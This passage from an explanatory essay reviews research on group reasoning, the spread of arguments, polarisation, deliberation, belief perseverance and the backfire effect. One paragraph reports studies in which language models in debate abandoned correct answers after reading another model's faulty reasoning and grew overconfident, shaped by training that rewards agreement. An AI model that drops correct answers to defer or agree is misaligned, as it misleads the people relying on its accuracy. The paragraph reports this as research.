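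Groups can also beat the benchmark by combining partial solutions. To solve the card task, people have to see that the 7 matters and that the 4 doesn't. Suppose that 30% of people see each point, and that seeing one doesn't affect the chance of seeing the other. Then only 9% of people (0.3 × 0.3) will solve the task alone. In a group of five, the chance that at least one member sees a given point is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and the chance that the group has both points is 69%. In a group of six, the chance of having both is 78%. The 30% is made up, but the example shows that groups could reach 75% even if hardly any member already had the full answer.

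When a group outperforms its best member, psychologists call it an assembly bonus. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber described how members who each hold a bit of the best solution "manage to stitch them together". To do this, people must accept part of what someone says and reject the rest, which is harder than recognising a complete solution.

### Arguments, confidence and deference

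A group might also adopt the right answer because the person who has it sounds surest. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier first tested this without groups. They gave 42 students in Paris the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones, then showed them a printed argument from an earlier participant, without indicating how confident that person had been. In 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, and 18 times (45%) the student switched. In 35 cases, a student with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one, and nobody switched.

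Their next experiment used a different problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she isn't married, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

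Of the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39% changed their minds after reading this argument, and nearly all of them could then explain the solution. The more confident half switched slightly more often than the less confident half (42% against 36%), though the difference could easily be due to chance. If confidence decided the matter, the more confident half should have switched less often. Across both halves, the most common confidence rating was the top of the scale, "As confident as in the things I'm most confident about".

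To test whether people had switched merely because the argument sounded clever, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another *married* person. The right answer was now that there is no way to tell, and the same argument for "yes" was no longer valid. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by it.

Confident people have more chance to dominate when a group talks face to face. In the third experiment, 98 Swiss students answered the Linda question alone and then in groups of three to five. Alone, 22% gave the right answer with a proper justification, compared with 14 of the 22 groups in the analysis (64%) after discussion. In 11 groups, at least one member had already solved the problem, and all 11 adopted the right answer, even though the most confident member had been wrong in four of them. In the other three successful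 groups, every member had started out wrong, which is direct evidence that groups can do better than "truth wins" predicts.

Trouche and colleagues excluded one group that failed even though a member had solved the problem. The group argued that some people, such as widowers, might not clearly count as either "married" or "not married." Its members had understood the logic, so the exclusion is reasonable, but it helps make the group results look perfect.

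The students then tried two new problems alone, one of which had the opposite answer so that they couldn't succeed just by saying yes. The share of students who solved both was 39%, compared with the 22% who had solved the first problem on their own. Students who had only deferred to a confident classmate couldn't have done this.

An experiment with 151 French ten-year-olds gave more mixed results. On two of three arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a member who had the right answer adopted it. The third problem was a version of the horse-trading puzzle with stamps, and only 8 of 13 such groups got it right. On this problem, knowing who was right predicted a group's answer no better than knowing who was most confident. Trouche and colleagues suggest that children who had the right answer found it hard to contradict a confident classmate defending the intuitive one.

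Earlier studies had also found that confidence matters. In a 1997 study by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, pairs solved easy mathematical problems. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of these pairs chose that partner's answer, although the other partner wasn't necessarily right. Other researchers found that when only one person in a group has the right answer, that person often keeps quiet if unsure of it. Whether truth wins therefore depends on people being willing to speak as well as on others being able to judge what they say.

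Mike Oaksford and his colleagues proposed two other explanations for the success of groups. The first is that members spot the cleverest person and copy that person's answer. Mercier and Sperber reply that, in transcripts, most people hold out until someone shows them why they are wrong. Copying the cleverest person also wouldn't work very well, because general intelligence correlates only 0.33 with success on the card task. The second explanation is that people try harder in company. But groups usually achieve less than their members could, and paying people, even large sums, generally doesn't improve their reasoning.

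### How far can an argument spread?

If people accept an answer because they understand it, they should be able to convince others. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested this with 226 first-year students in Lyon, in 12 groups of 11 to 25. The students sat in a rectangle and worked on the bat-and-ball problem and the Linda problem. They answered each problem individually five times, first after 20 seconds and then at one-minute intervals. Six of the groups could then talk to their neighbours, at most eight people each, to try to reach agreement across the whole group. The other six groups had the same aim but could only look at their neighbours' answers in silence.

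In the groups that talked, the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 2.5 with each minute of discussion, on both problems. In the silent groups, they rose by a factor of about 1.2 on the bat and ball problem and hardly at all on the other. People who could see others' answers didn't progress faster than people working alone. Since the silent groups also had company and the same goal, the experiment counts against the idea that people reason better in groups simply because they are more motivated.

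The right answer spread even when very few students had it at first. It prevailed in one group where two of 14 students started with it, and in another where three of 24 did. But "truth wins" only works if somebody has the right answer, or enough pieces of it. In one discussion group, nobody had it at the start or at the end.

Claidière and colleagues then tested whether arguments get worse as people pass them on, as stories usually do. In an online experiment with 423 people, the first participants solved the Linda problem and wrote down their reasons. The next participants gave an answer, read one of these arguments, and could then change their answer and write their own argument. The chain continued for eight generations, and the arguments were as convincing at the end as at the beginning.

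This result partly reflects how the experiment worked, because at each step the researchers passed on only complete and correct arguments by people who had started with the wrong answer. But the participants don't seem to have just repeated what they read, as they often changed the wording or added missing steps. In a follow-up experiment, people read incomplete arguments, such as the bare claim that Linda's marital status made no difference. These convinced 22% of the people who had been wrong, compared with 50% for complete arguments. Of the 26 people convinced by incomplete arguments, 18 then wrote a complete one.

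Other experiments compared the influence of arguments with that of a majority and of an authority. The table shows how many people gave up the usual wrong answer for the right one.

| What people learned | Share who switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 earlier participants gave the right answer | 0% |
| The same, with an argument for each answer | 62% |
| 45 of 50 earlier participants gave the wrong answer, with an argument for each answer | 47% |
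| The experimenters said which answer was right | 39% |
| The same, with an argument | 78% |

The majority had no effect without an argument. With arguments, people switched somewhat more often when the majority was right, but the samples were too small to show whether this difference was real. Authority did persuade people, which isn't surprising because the answer came from those who had set the problem. But only 7 of the 22 people who accepted the answer on authority alone could explain it properly, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also read an argument. Only 1 of 35 new participants came to understand the right answer after reading some of the faulty explanations from people who had relied on authority. Telling new participants that "the experimenters told us" persuaded 4 of 28, none of whom could explain why the answer was right.

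Claidière and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how far an argument could spread through a population. In each generation, 10% of people find the answer alone, and the others each receive a number of arguments from the previous generation. Anyone who receives at least one correct argument has a fixed chance e of being convinced and able to pass it on. With one argument each, the share x who have the right answer settles where x = 0.1 + 0.9ex. This gives 18% if e is 50%, and only 53% if e is 90%. People who receive several arguments do much better, because at least one is likely to be correct. With an e of 50%, four arguments each are enough to bring the share above half.

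In the follow-up experiment, complete arguments both convinced people and left them able to explain the answer 33% of the time. At that rate, no more than about 40% of the model's population could ever reach the right answer, however many arguments they read (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.33). In most of the discussion groups, nearly everyone ended up with the right answer, so conversation must help in a way that reading one argument does not, probably because people can ask questions and hear replies to their own objections.

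### Does it work in other cultures?

Most of these participants were Western students, and some scholars have suggested that people in East Asia dislike open argument. In a Japanese study of the card task, 20% of participants succeeded alone and 63% in groups. The improvement was smaller than in Moshman and Geil's study, partly because more people could solve the task alone. If 20% succeed alone, truth wins predicts that 59% of groups of four and 67% of groups of five will succeed, so groups of that size could reach about 63% without an assembly bonus. Boku, Yama and Mercier (2018), in *Robust Improvements on Reasoning Performance Following Discussion in Japan*, again found a significant benefit from discussion.

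Japanese pairs who estimated the weights of animals also improved, but only when they gave a final estimate in private. The researchers thought people had given way to their partners to keep the peace, even when they knew this didn't make the joint answer more accurate. If so, culture affects what people will say in public more than how they judge an argument.

Castelain, Girotto and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population*, with two studies of indigenous Maya in Guatemala who had little Western-style schooling. Discussion improved their reasoning too. They showed the myside bias when they reasoned alone, and arguments for the right answer convinced them more often than arguments for a wrong one. Mercier and Sperber predict this combination, and Western education is unlikely to have produced it.

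But discussion doesn't help with every logical problem. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, asked 239 Argentinian students whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed from their premises. When the conclusion did follow, students in groups were right 81% of the time and students working alone 68%. When the conclusion was believable but didn't follow, groups did worse than individuals, answering correctly 50% of the time compared with 61%. One such argument was that no writers are actresses and some famous women are actresses, so some writers aren't famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if every writer were a famous woman.

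The statistics make these differences look more certain than they are, because Massolo and colleagues counted every member of a group separately even though each group gave one answer. In a second study with 115 students, groups again improved only on valid arguments. One likely reason they didn't improve on invalid ones is that everyone already believed the conclusion, so nobody had a motive to look for the flaw. This would fit the argumentative theory, which predicts that people are demanding only when they disagree, but it would also mean that groups help least with the mistakes everyone is most inclined to make.

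### Questions without a proof

Nobody can prove a forecast or a guess about a building's height the way they can prove that the ball costs 5 cents. It is less obvious that discussion should help with such estimates, because averaging many independent guesses already works well, and people who talk may come to share the same errors.

In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment in which a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then by agreeing on answers in groups of five. The average of the groups' answers was much more accurate than the average of the individual ones. Even the average from four groups, or 20 people, was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's first estimates. The groups had no contact with one another, so one group's errors could still cancel out another's, an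 advantage that would have been lost in a single discussion among all 5,180 people.

Medical diagnosis lies in between, because there is a right answer but the evidence may not settle it. In a German experiment that Wolf Hautz and colleagues published in 2015, medical students working in pairs diagnosed about two-thirds of simulated cases correctly, while students working alone got half right. In a forecasting tournament, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that people randomly assigned to online teams predicted world events more accurately than people who worked alone. Team members argued about their forecasts, but they also shared news and encouraged one another, so the tournament doesn't show how much of the benefit came from argument.

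Discussion can also fail to bring out what people know. In "hidden profile" experiments, each group member receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the group can find the best option only by combining the private facts. A 2012 review of 65 studies by Li Lu and colleagues found that these groups were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the facts. The groups spent too much time discussing what everyone already knew. This is a problem for the idea that people combine partial solutions. According to the argumentative theory, people will mention a private fact if it supports the option they already prefer, but have little reason to volunteer one that doesn't.

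### When discussion makes people more extreme

In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie asked people from two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and one mostly conservative, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex partnerships with others from their own city. Liberals generally became more liberal and conservatives more conservative. Psychologists call this group polarisation, and it also occurs on non-political subjects.

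Mercier's table would explain this polarisation, since people who agree pile up reasons that nobody criticises. Mercier and Sperber point out that when members disagree, discussion often makes their views less extreme. They also argue that people who agree don't normally debate, so polarisation is mostly a product of experiments and of institutions, such as juries, that force them to. This is hard to accept, because people who agree about politics talk about it a lot, even if they don't debate one another, and can exchange reasons without arguing.

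Even like-minded groups don't always polarise. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä had Finns discuss immigration either with people who shared their view or in mixed groups. The groups had trained moderators, rules for discussion and background facts. People hostile to immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only with each other. Good procedure can apparently make up for some of the criticism that opponents would otherwise provide.

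Disagreement may not be enough if members want different things, so Mercier expects discussion to help only when they share some incentives. A seller and a buyer may each understand the other's argument and refuse to admit it. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, show that even competitors can meet this condition. They replaced discussion of the card task with competitive auctions, and people learned as much from these as from ordinary groups. A bidder still gains by being right, even if someone else loses. Groups seem to need each member to have an interest in finding the right answer, whether or not they want the others to benefit.

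In a later chapter on argument and collaborative reasoning, Moshman also concludes that groups can be either more or less rational than their members. He stresses respect for reasons and for persons, and says the quality of argument depends partly on a group's size and circumstances. If twenty people split an hour equally, each gets three minutes to talk, so most objections in a large meeting will go unspoken.

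### Citizens' deliberation

Political questions are hard for groups to settle because they rarely have provable answers and people care about the result for different reasons. In a 2008 review of research on public deliberation, the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the findings mixed or inconclusive. Discussion sometimes brought people's views together and sometimes drove them apart.

The best-known method is the deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed. The organisers recruit a representative sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material, and the participants then talk in moderated groups and question experts. In America in One Room, a 2019 event in Texas, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing issues such as immigration and health care. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and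 they felt more warmly towards each other. A control group who stayed at home changed much less.

These citizens had also read the briefing material, heard experts and met people unlike themselves, any of which could have changed their minds. An earlier deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, isolated the effect of discussion. Participants considered whether to expand an airport, already a heated local issue, and whether towns should share tax revenue, which few people had thought about. Half discussed the airport first and half the taxes, and the researchers measured everyone's opinions between the two discussions. Discussion changed views about the taxes a lot and views about the airport only slightly. Mercier's table would predict this, because a decent argument should be able to change a weak opinion but not a strong one.

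In a more recent trial, published in Science in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues used a language model as a mediator for small groups drawn from more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member wrote down an opinion on a question, and the model drafted statements that the whole group might accept. Members criticised the draft they liked best, and the model revised it. People preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the members never spoke to one another, so the trial shows that people can find common ground without arguing. Like most research on deliberation, it measured agreement, and a group can agree on something false.

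### Debates between language models

Researchers have also tested whether debate makes language models' answers more accurate. In 2025 Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues compared debates between models with a simple majority vote on their first answers, and found that the vote accounted for most of the improvement. Andrea Wynn and colleagues found the same year that debate sometimes lowered accuracy, because models often gave up a correct answer after reading another model's faulty reasoning. In another 2025 study, models arguing opposite sides grew more confident of winning as the debate went on, although they could not both win. This looks like the one-sidedness that Mercier and Sperber expect of human speakers, but the models were poor at evaluating each other's arguments. By contrast, when Trouche and colleagues showed arguments for a wrong answer to people who had solved a problem, hardly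 anyone switched. These results can't show why humans evolved to reason, because the models learned from human writing and from training that often rewards agreement. They do show that exchanging arguments is not enough for a group to reach the right answer, and that some members must also be able to reject bad arguments.

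## Do people keep beliefs when the evidence turns against them?

In the group experiments, most people gave up a wrong answer once somebody showed them why it was wrong. The best-known evidence of stubbornness comes instead from people reading alone, when a news report or written argument contradicts something they believe. Researchers have studied four separate findings here, which popular accounts treat as one. People may keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. They may accept a correction but still use the old information when they think about related questions. They may rate a study as better because they like its conclusion. And they may become more convinced of a belief when they meet evidence against it, though this reaction has much less support than the others.

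### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Belief perseverance means keeping a belief after finding out that the evidence behind it was worthless. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, studied it in 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, all of them female. Participants tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity, and the experimenters told them they had done well or badly. Afterwards, the experimenters admitted they had chosen the scores at random beforehand. Participants understood and accepted this, but those given good scores still rated their ability higher and expected to do better in future than those given bad ones.

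In the experiment with undergraduates, observers who watched the test and overheard the admission also kept their first impressions of the participants. Nobody had scored the observers, so pride can't be the only cause. The participants' false ideas about themselves generally disappeared when the experimenters also explained belief perseverance.

Pride does seem to make a difference. In 2008 Corey Guenther and Mark Alicke ran a similar experiment with a word-identification task. When they discredited a good score, performers and observers went on thinking equally well of the performer's ability. When they discredited a bad score, performers rated themselves significantly higher than observers did. The performers held on to less of the bad news than the observers, though they may still have kept some of it. Guenther and Alicke describe belief perseverance as one of the most reliable phenomena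 in social psychology.

One plausible cause is that people explain a result to themselves as soon as they hear it. A student who is told that she is good at spotting fake notes may recall that her friends always confide in her. When the experimenter withdraws the score, she still has that reason to think she is perceptive. In 1980 Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross tested this idea with case histories of two firefighters, which suggested either that people who take risks make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Participants still believed in the connection after learning that the cases were invented, and those who had written an explanation of it believed in it more.

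This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people reach a conclusion first and then find reasons that mostly support it. But it isn't strong evidence for their theory, because nobody in these experiments was arguing, and an ordinary account of memory would predict much the same result.

### Corrections that people remember but don't use

*Correcting vaccine misinformation* (Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, 2023) describes the continued influence effect as the tendency to keep relying on misinformation after it has been corrected. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the classic experiments in 1994. Participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Most participants remembered the correction, but when asked what might have caused the explosions, many still mentioned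 the paint or the gas.

They did this much less when the reports offered another cause, such as arson. Without one, the correction leaves the fire unexplained, and the closet is the only explanation available.

Corrections clearly change beliefs, but reviewers disagree about how much the misinformation still influences people afterward. In 2017 Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues pooled 52 samples with 6,878 people. Corrections changed beliefs by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, but the misinformation still had an effect of 0.75 to 1.06. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a much smaller remaining effect, equivalent to a correlation of .05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant (p = .045). The two teams chose different experiments and comparisons, so the size of the remaining effect is uncertain.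 Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, adds that corrections work less well on real political questions, and that the published averages may be too high because successful experiments are easier to publish.

Nobody in Johnson and Seifert's experiments had a stake in the warehouse, so the wish to reach a particular conclusion can't explain why they kept relying on retracted information. This looks like a failure of inference, in which people use a vivid piece of information without checking whether it still holds. The argumentative theory does little to explain that failure. But reasoning can make the problem worse. Chan and colleagues found that misinformation had a more lasting influence when people had come up with reasons to support it, as we would expect from Anderson's firefighter experiment.

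### Judging a study by its result

Biased assimilation means rating evidence higher when it supports one's view. For *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with strong and consistent opinions, half in favour and half against.

Each student read about two studies invented by the researchers, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. Students first saw a card with only the result, then read about the method, some criticisms of it and the authors' replies. In a later replication's version of these materials, critics complained that choosing different states might have produced the opposite result,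 and the authors replied that they had tried this and found much the same.

Students gave higher marks to whichever study agreed with them. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online in 2014 and found a very similar pattern. The table shows how well people thought each study was conducted, on a scale from −8 to 8.

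| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| **1979:** study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| **1979:** study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| **2014:** study finding deterrence | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| **2014:** study finding no deterrence | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Biased assimilation is therefore well established, at least for this topic. Lord and colleagues also concluded that the same mixed evidence can make opposing sides disagree more, an effect psychologists call attitude polarisation. After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. If the effect is real, more research on a controversy could deepen the disagreement. Later research has supported attitude polarisation much less well than biased assimilation.

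### Saying that one's view has hardened

Lord and colleagues asked students how much their opinions had changed. People who have just criticised an unwelcome study may well feel more certain than before, even if they would still give the same answer to a question about the death penalty. Later researchers asked people the same question before and after they read the evidence, and compared the answers. Guess and Coppock list five replications, including one by Arthur Miller and colleagues in 1993, and say that none using this more direct measure found polarisation. When Guess and Coppock asked their own participants to report how they had changed, polarisation reappeared, with each side saying it had moved by about three points.

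Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao suggested in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that the word "polarisation" covers two different changes. Someone with a moderate opinion may become extreme, which they consider genuine polarisation, or someone with no opinion may form a moderate one. They found that genuine polarisation happens after people read mixed evidence, but not often. They also offered data suggesting that thinking about the subject is enough to cause such changes, even without new evidence.

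The original experiment had another weakness, which a better measure doesn't fix. Every student read one study on each side, so the researchers couldn't measure the effect of the evidence by comparing students who had read different studies. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned 686 participants to read two studies in favour of deterrence, two against it, or some other combination.

Two studies in favour of the death penalty left both its supporters and its opponents more supportive of it than two studies against it did. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, according to the corrected figures in *Errata*, a note on the article. The difference among supporters came mostly from the studies against deterrence, each of which lowered their support by about a third of a point. The estimates for opponents were too small to distinguish from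 no change. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that supporters responded to opposing studies and only weak evidence that opponents did, but neither group moved in the opposite direction to the evidence.

Before-and-after measures can miss some strengthening of belief, because a person who starts at the top of the scale can't score any higher. But this can't explain why supporters' scores fell after they read studies they disliked.

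Beliefs about whether the death penalty reduces crime moved further than support for it. Going from two studies against deterrence to two in favour raised the belief by 0.9 to 1 point, both among people with extreme views and among the rest, and raised support by about 0.4. The smaller change in support need not be stubbornness, since someone can accept that executions deter murderers and still think the state has no right to kill. A researcher who measures only opinions will therefore underestimate how much people learn from facts.

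Guess and Coppock ran two more experiments. In one, about 2,100 Americans saw graphs in which states with stricter gun laws had either less gun crime or more. In the other, 1,169 people watched videos for or against a higher minimum wage. Among those who started with an extreme position on wages, a favourable video raised the minimum they wanted by 71 cents an hour, and an unfavourable one lowered it by $1.54. Only one of the many results went in the opposite direction from the evidence. It came from people who thought gun control was unimportant, who seem the least likely to be defending a conviction, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

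The best evidence on the other side comes from two experiments on gun control and affirmative action that Charles Taber and Milton Lodge published in 2006. They told students to be even-handed, but the students still rated arguments they agreed with as stronger, spent longer on those they disagreed with, and mostly wrote down objections to them. Students with strong opinions or a good knowledge of politics also tended to become more extreme in their views. Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after, which makes it harder to dismiss this polarisation as a quirk of self-report. But the experiments had no comparison group that thought about gun control without reading any arguments, so they can't rule out Kuhn and Lao's explanation that thinking about the issue was enough to polarise people.

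### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

The backfire effect occurs when a correction or counterargument makes people believe the claim it disputes more strongly. The effect is known mainly from an article that Nyhan published with Jason Reifler in 2010. In five experiments, students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read mock news stories in which a politician made a misleading claim. Some versions then corrected the claim. In two of the experiments, conservatives who read the correction were more likely to accept the false claim than conservatives who didn't.

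| Share who accepted the claim | No correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| **Iraq had weapons of mass destruction:** conservatives (33 people) | 32% | 64% |
| **Iraq had weapons of mass destruction:** everyone else (97) | 22% | 13% |
| **Bush's tax cuts raised government revenue:** conservatives (60) | 36% | 67% |
| **Bush's tax cuts raised government revenue:** everyone else (136) | 31% | 28% |

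These differences are striking, but they are based on very few people. The statement about Iraq was also unusually long. It said that Iraq had had large stockpiles of weapons, and that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived. A conservative who had just read that there were no stockpiles might have been drawn to this explanation for why nobody had found any. Agreeing with the statement was still a mistake, since the correction contradicted it.

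Nyhan and Reifler tried the Iraq correction again a few months later, with simpler wording, and this time it worked on conservatives. They suggested this was because the Bush administration had stopped relying on the weapons to justify the war, or because conservatives now cared less about the subject. In another experiment, a correction about stem-cell research had no significant effect on liberals, the group most likely to believe the claim, but it didn't backfire either.

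Wood and Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), looked for the effect on a much larger scale. They ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people, covering 52 issues they chose because a backfire seemed likely, and found no backfire. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, reported on an earlier version of the study with 8,100 participants and 36 issues. In that version, Wood and Porter found one backfire, on the Iraqi weapons, which went away when they used simpler wording.

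Unreliable measurement may explain many of the reported backfires. Suppose that a correction lowers everyone's belief in a claim by half a point on a ten-point scale, but that people's answers also vary at random from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between a person's two answers then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. About 41% of people will seem to believe the claim more after the correction, even though everyone's belief fell. Averaging four such questions reduces this to 32%. In a small group, the same noise can make even the average belief seem to rise.

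In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022), Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues tested this explanation with 21 false claims and two samples, of 388 and 532 people. Some participants read corrections, while others just rated the claims twice. No claim backfired more often among people who read a correction than among those who didn't. The claims that seemed to backfire most were those with the least reliable ratings (correlations of −.61 and −.73), not those that mattered most to people's view of the world. According to The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026), a blog post on this research, 81% of the backfire effects in an earlier review came from studies that used a single measure.

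Some researchers had proposed another, nonpolitical kind of backfire. A correction has to repeat the false claim, and repetition might make the claim feel familiar and therefore true. Ecker and colleagues used misinformation about vaccines to test this idea and the idea that frightening corrections backfire, but couldn't replicate either effect. Swire-Thompson and colleagues advise fact-checkers not to hold back corrections for fear of a backfire.

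Nyhan now considers backfire effects extremely rare. He points out that his article with Reifler found one in only two of five experiments, and that journalists and other researchers treated it as a general law. His reassessment carries some weight because he helped make the effect famous and later worked with Wood and Porter on another experiment, in which correcting one of Donald Trump's claims about crime made the beliefs of both parties' supporters more accurate.

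### Why false beliefs last anyway

In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans and 51% of Republicans said that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. If corrections work on individuals, it may seem odd that so many people were still wrong twelve years after the invasion.

Nyhan thinks that corrections wear off and that most people who need them never see them. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. Meanwhile, politicians and commentators kept repeating that he was born elsewhere. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a false or dubious article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check of that article.

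Few people read fact-checks, so a poll can make a population look closed to evidence even if most of its members would respond to evidence they saw. The argumentative theory is about what people do with the reasons that reach them, so it does not explain why fact-checks have so few readers.

### Does the bias lie in judging an argument or in answering it?

Biased assimilation is a more serious problem for the theory than the backfire effect. Mercier and Sperber expect listeners to judge arguments fairly, but students who rate a study higher or lower depending on its result don't seem to do that.

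Mercier replies that people judge an argument fairly at first and that the bias comes in afterwards, when they think of objections that nobody answers, as Sarah did when Martin couldn't get to his phone. By the time participants in an experiment fill in a questionnaire, these objections have lowered their opinion of the argument.

Kari Edwards and Edward Smith reported results in 1996 that fit this sequence. Their participants spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, had more thoughts about them, mostly objections, and rated them as weaker. Kuhn and Lao's suggestion that thinking alone can shift attitudes also fits, as does a 1973 experiment by Sadler and Tesser. Participants in that experiment met someone very pleasant or very unpleasant. Those who then had time to think about this person ended up with more extreme opinions than those whom the experimenters distracted.

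This reply could protect the theory from almost any result. If a fair rating counts as evidence that people evaluate arguments fairly, and an unfair rating counts as evidence that they have been producing objections, no rating can show that evaluation is biased. Mercier offers two independent grounds for his account. In other experiments, people can tell good arguments from bad ones, and they change their minds much more readily when somebody answers their objections.

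Both grounds are weaker than they look. People can be sensitive to an argument's quality and still be biased, just as a teacher who adds ten marks to her favourite pupils' essays may still rank each pupil's essays in the right order. Discussion works best in experiments that use problems with provable answers, about which nobody has strong feelings. In the New Haven deliberative poll, talking barely changed opinions about the airport, which people already cared about. Still, the argument from discussion has some force, because if people judged every unwelcome argument unfairly, they would also misjudge the replies to their objections, and talking would help very little even with logic problems.

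The death-penalty experiment contains evidence on both sides. In 1979, students who had seen only the results moved with the evidence, whether or not they liked it. Supporters said that the study finding no deterrence had moved them 0.7 points against the death penalty, and opponents said that the study finding deterrence had moved them 0.4 points in favour. After reading the details, criticisms and replies, supporters reported moving 0.7 points in favour and opponents 0.9 points against. Mercier would expect people to react fairly at first and then search for flaws in a biased way. But the fair first reaction did not recur in 2014. After seeing only an unwelcome result, supporters reported moving 0.2 points towards their own side, and opponents 0.4.

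Participants in these experiments didn't have to think of any criticisms, which is more awkward for Mercier. They read ready-made criticisms of both studies, along with replies. If a supporter of the death penalty accepted the criticisms of one study and dismissed those of the other, the difference was in how they evaluated other people's arguments. They may also have thought of their own objections, but nobody can tell, because they gave their ratings before they wrote their essays.

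Mercier could answer that such people are too easy on studies they like, rather than too hard on those they don't. He and Sperber expect people to be less critical when they already agree with a conclusion, and Trouche and colleagues explained their results with switched arguments this way. The ratings can't settle this because the researchers had no neutral readers and no independent measure of the studies' quality. It's also unclear whether a fair judge should ignore a study's result, since someone with good grounds for a belief may have some reason to doubt research that contradicts it.

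The finding that the backfire effect hardly ever occurs is evidence both against and for the argumentative theory. In 2016 Mercier treated backfires as real and explained them by unanswered objections. An account that can explain an effect that hardly ever occurs is probably too flexible. On the other hand, people who usually accept corrections must be evaluating them reasonably well. Flynn and Li, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, a summary of Wood and Porter's article, say the results support the idea that most people avoid the effort of arguing against a correction. This fits the theory's claim that people are lazy when they produce arguments, but it also means that the long search for objections that Edwards and Smith observed may be less common outside the laboratory.

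An experiment could separate judging evidence from arguing against it by varying how much opportunity people have to think of objections. Participants on both sides of an issue, and some with no opinion, would read strong and weak studies for each conclusion. Researchers would set the strength in advance using an objective criterion, such as whether the study had a control group. One group would rate each study immediately while holding a string of digits in memory, which should leave little room for objections. A second group would have plenty of time and write down their thoughts. A third would have the same amount of time, then get answers to their objections before rating the studies.

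If Mercier is right, the two sides should give similar ratings under memory load, move apart when they have time to think, and come closer again after hearing the answers. If evaluation itself is biased, they should differ from the start. Valdesolo and DeSteno had already used a similar method in an experiment where a second mental task stopped people from judging their own selfish choice more leniently than others did.

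Ratings given under memory load would need careful interpretation, because people who can't think properly may judge a study by whether they believe its conclusion. Suppose that neutral participants give a strong study 7 out of 10 and a weak one 4. If people who dislike the conclusion also give about 7 and 4, their first evaluation is fair. If they give 5 and 2, they can tell which study is better but take off two points for the result, and some of that deduction may be reasonable. If they give 3 and 3, either they can't recognise quality in a study whose conclusion they dislike, or the memory task has made them unable to judge any study. Their ratings of studies whose conclusions they like would show which.

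If listeners who disagreed with a conclusion rated a good argument for it 5 and a bad one 2, Mercier would have to stop calling listeners objective, but the evolutionary argument could survive because it requires only that good arguments persuade people more often than bad ones. Ratings of 3 for both arguments would be much worse for the theory. Speakers would then gain nothing by offering a good argument to people who disagreed, and the theory holds that reasoning evolved to persuade those people.

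## Is resistance to evidence motivated, or reasonable given what people already believe?

A supporter of the death penalty may rate a study against it poorly because they want the study to be wrong, which is motivated reasoning. Another supporter may give it the same low rating because everything they have read so far suggests that executions deter murder, so a study that finds otherwise probably contains a mistake. This second response may be entirely reasonable, and physicists react in much the same way when somebody reports a particle travelling faster than light. An experimenter who sees only the ratings can't tell which supporter is which.

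### Believing what one wants, within limits

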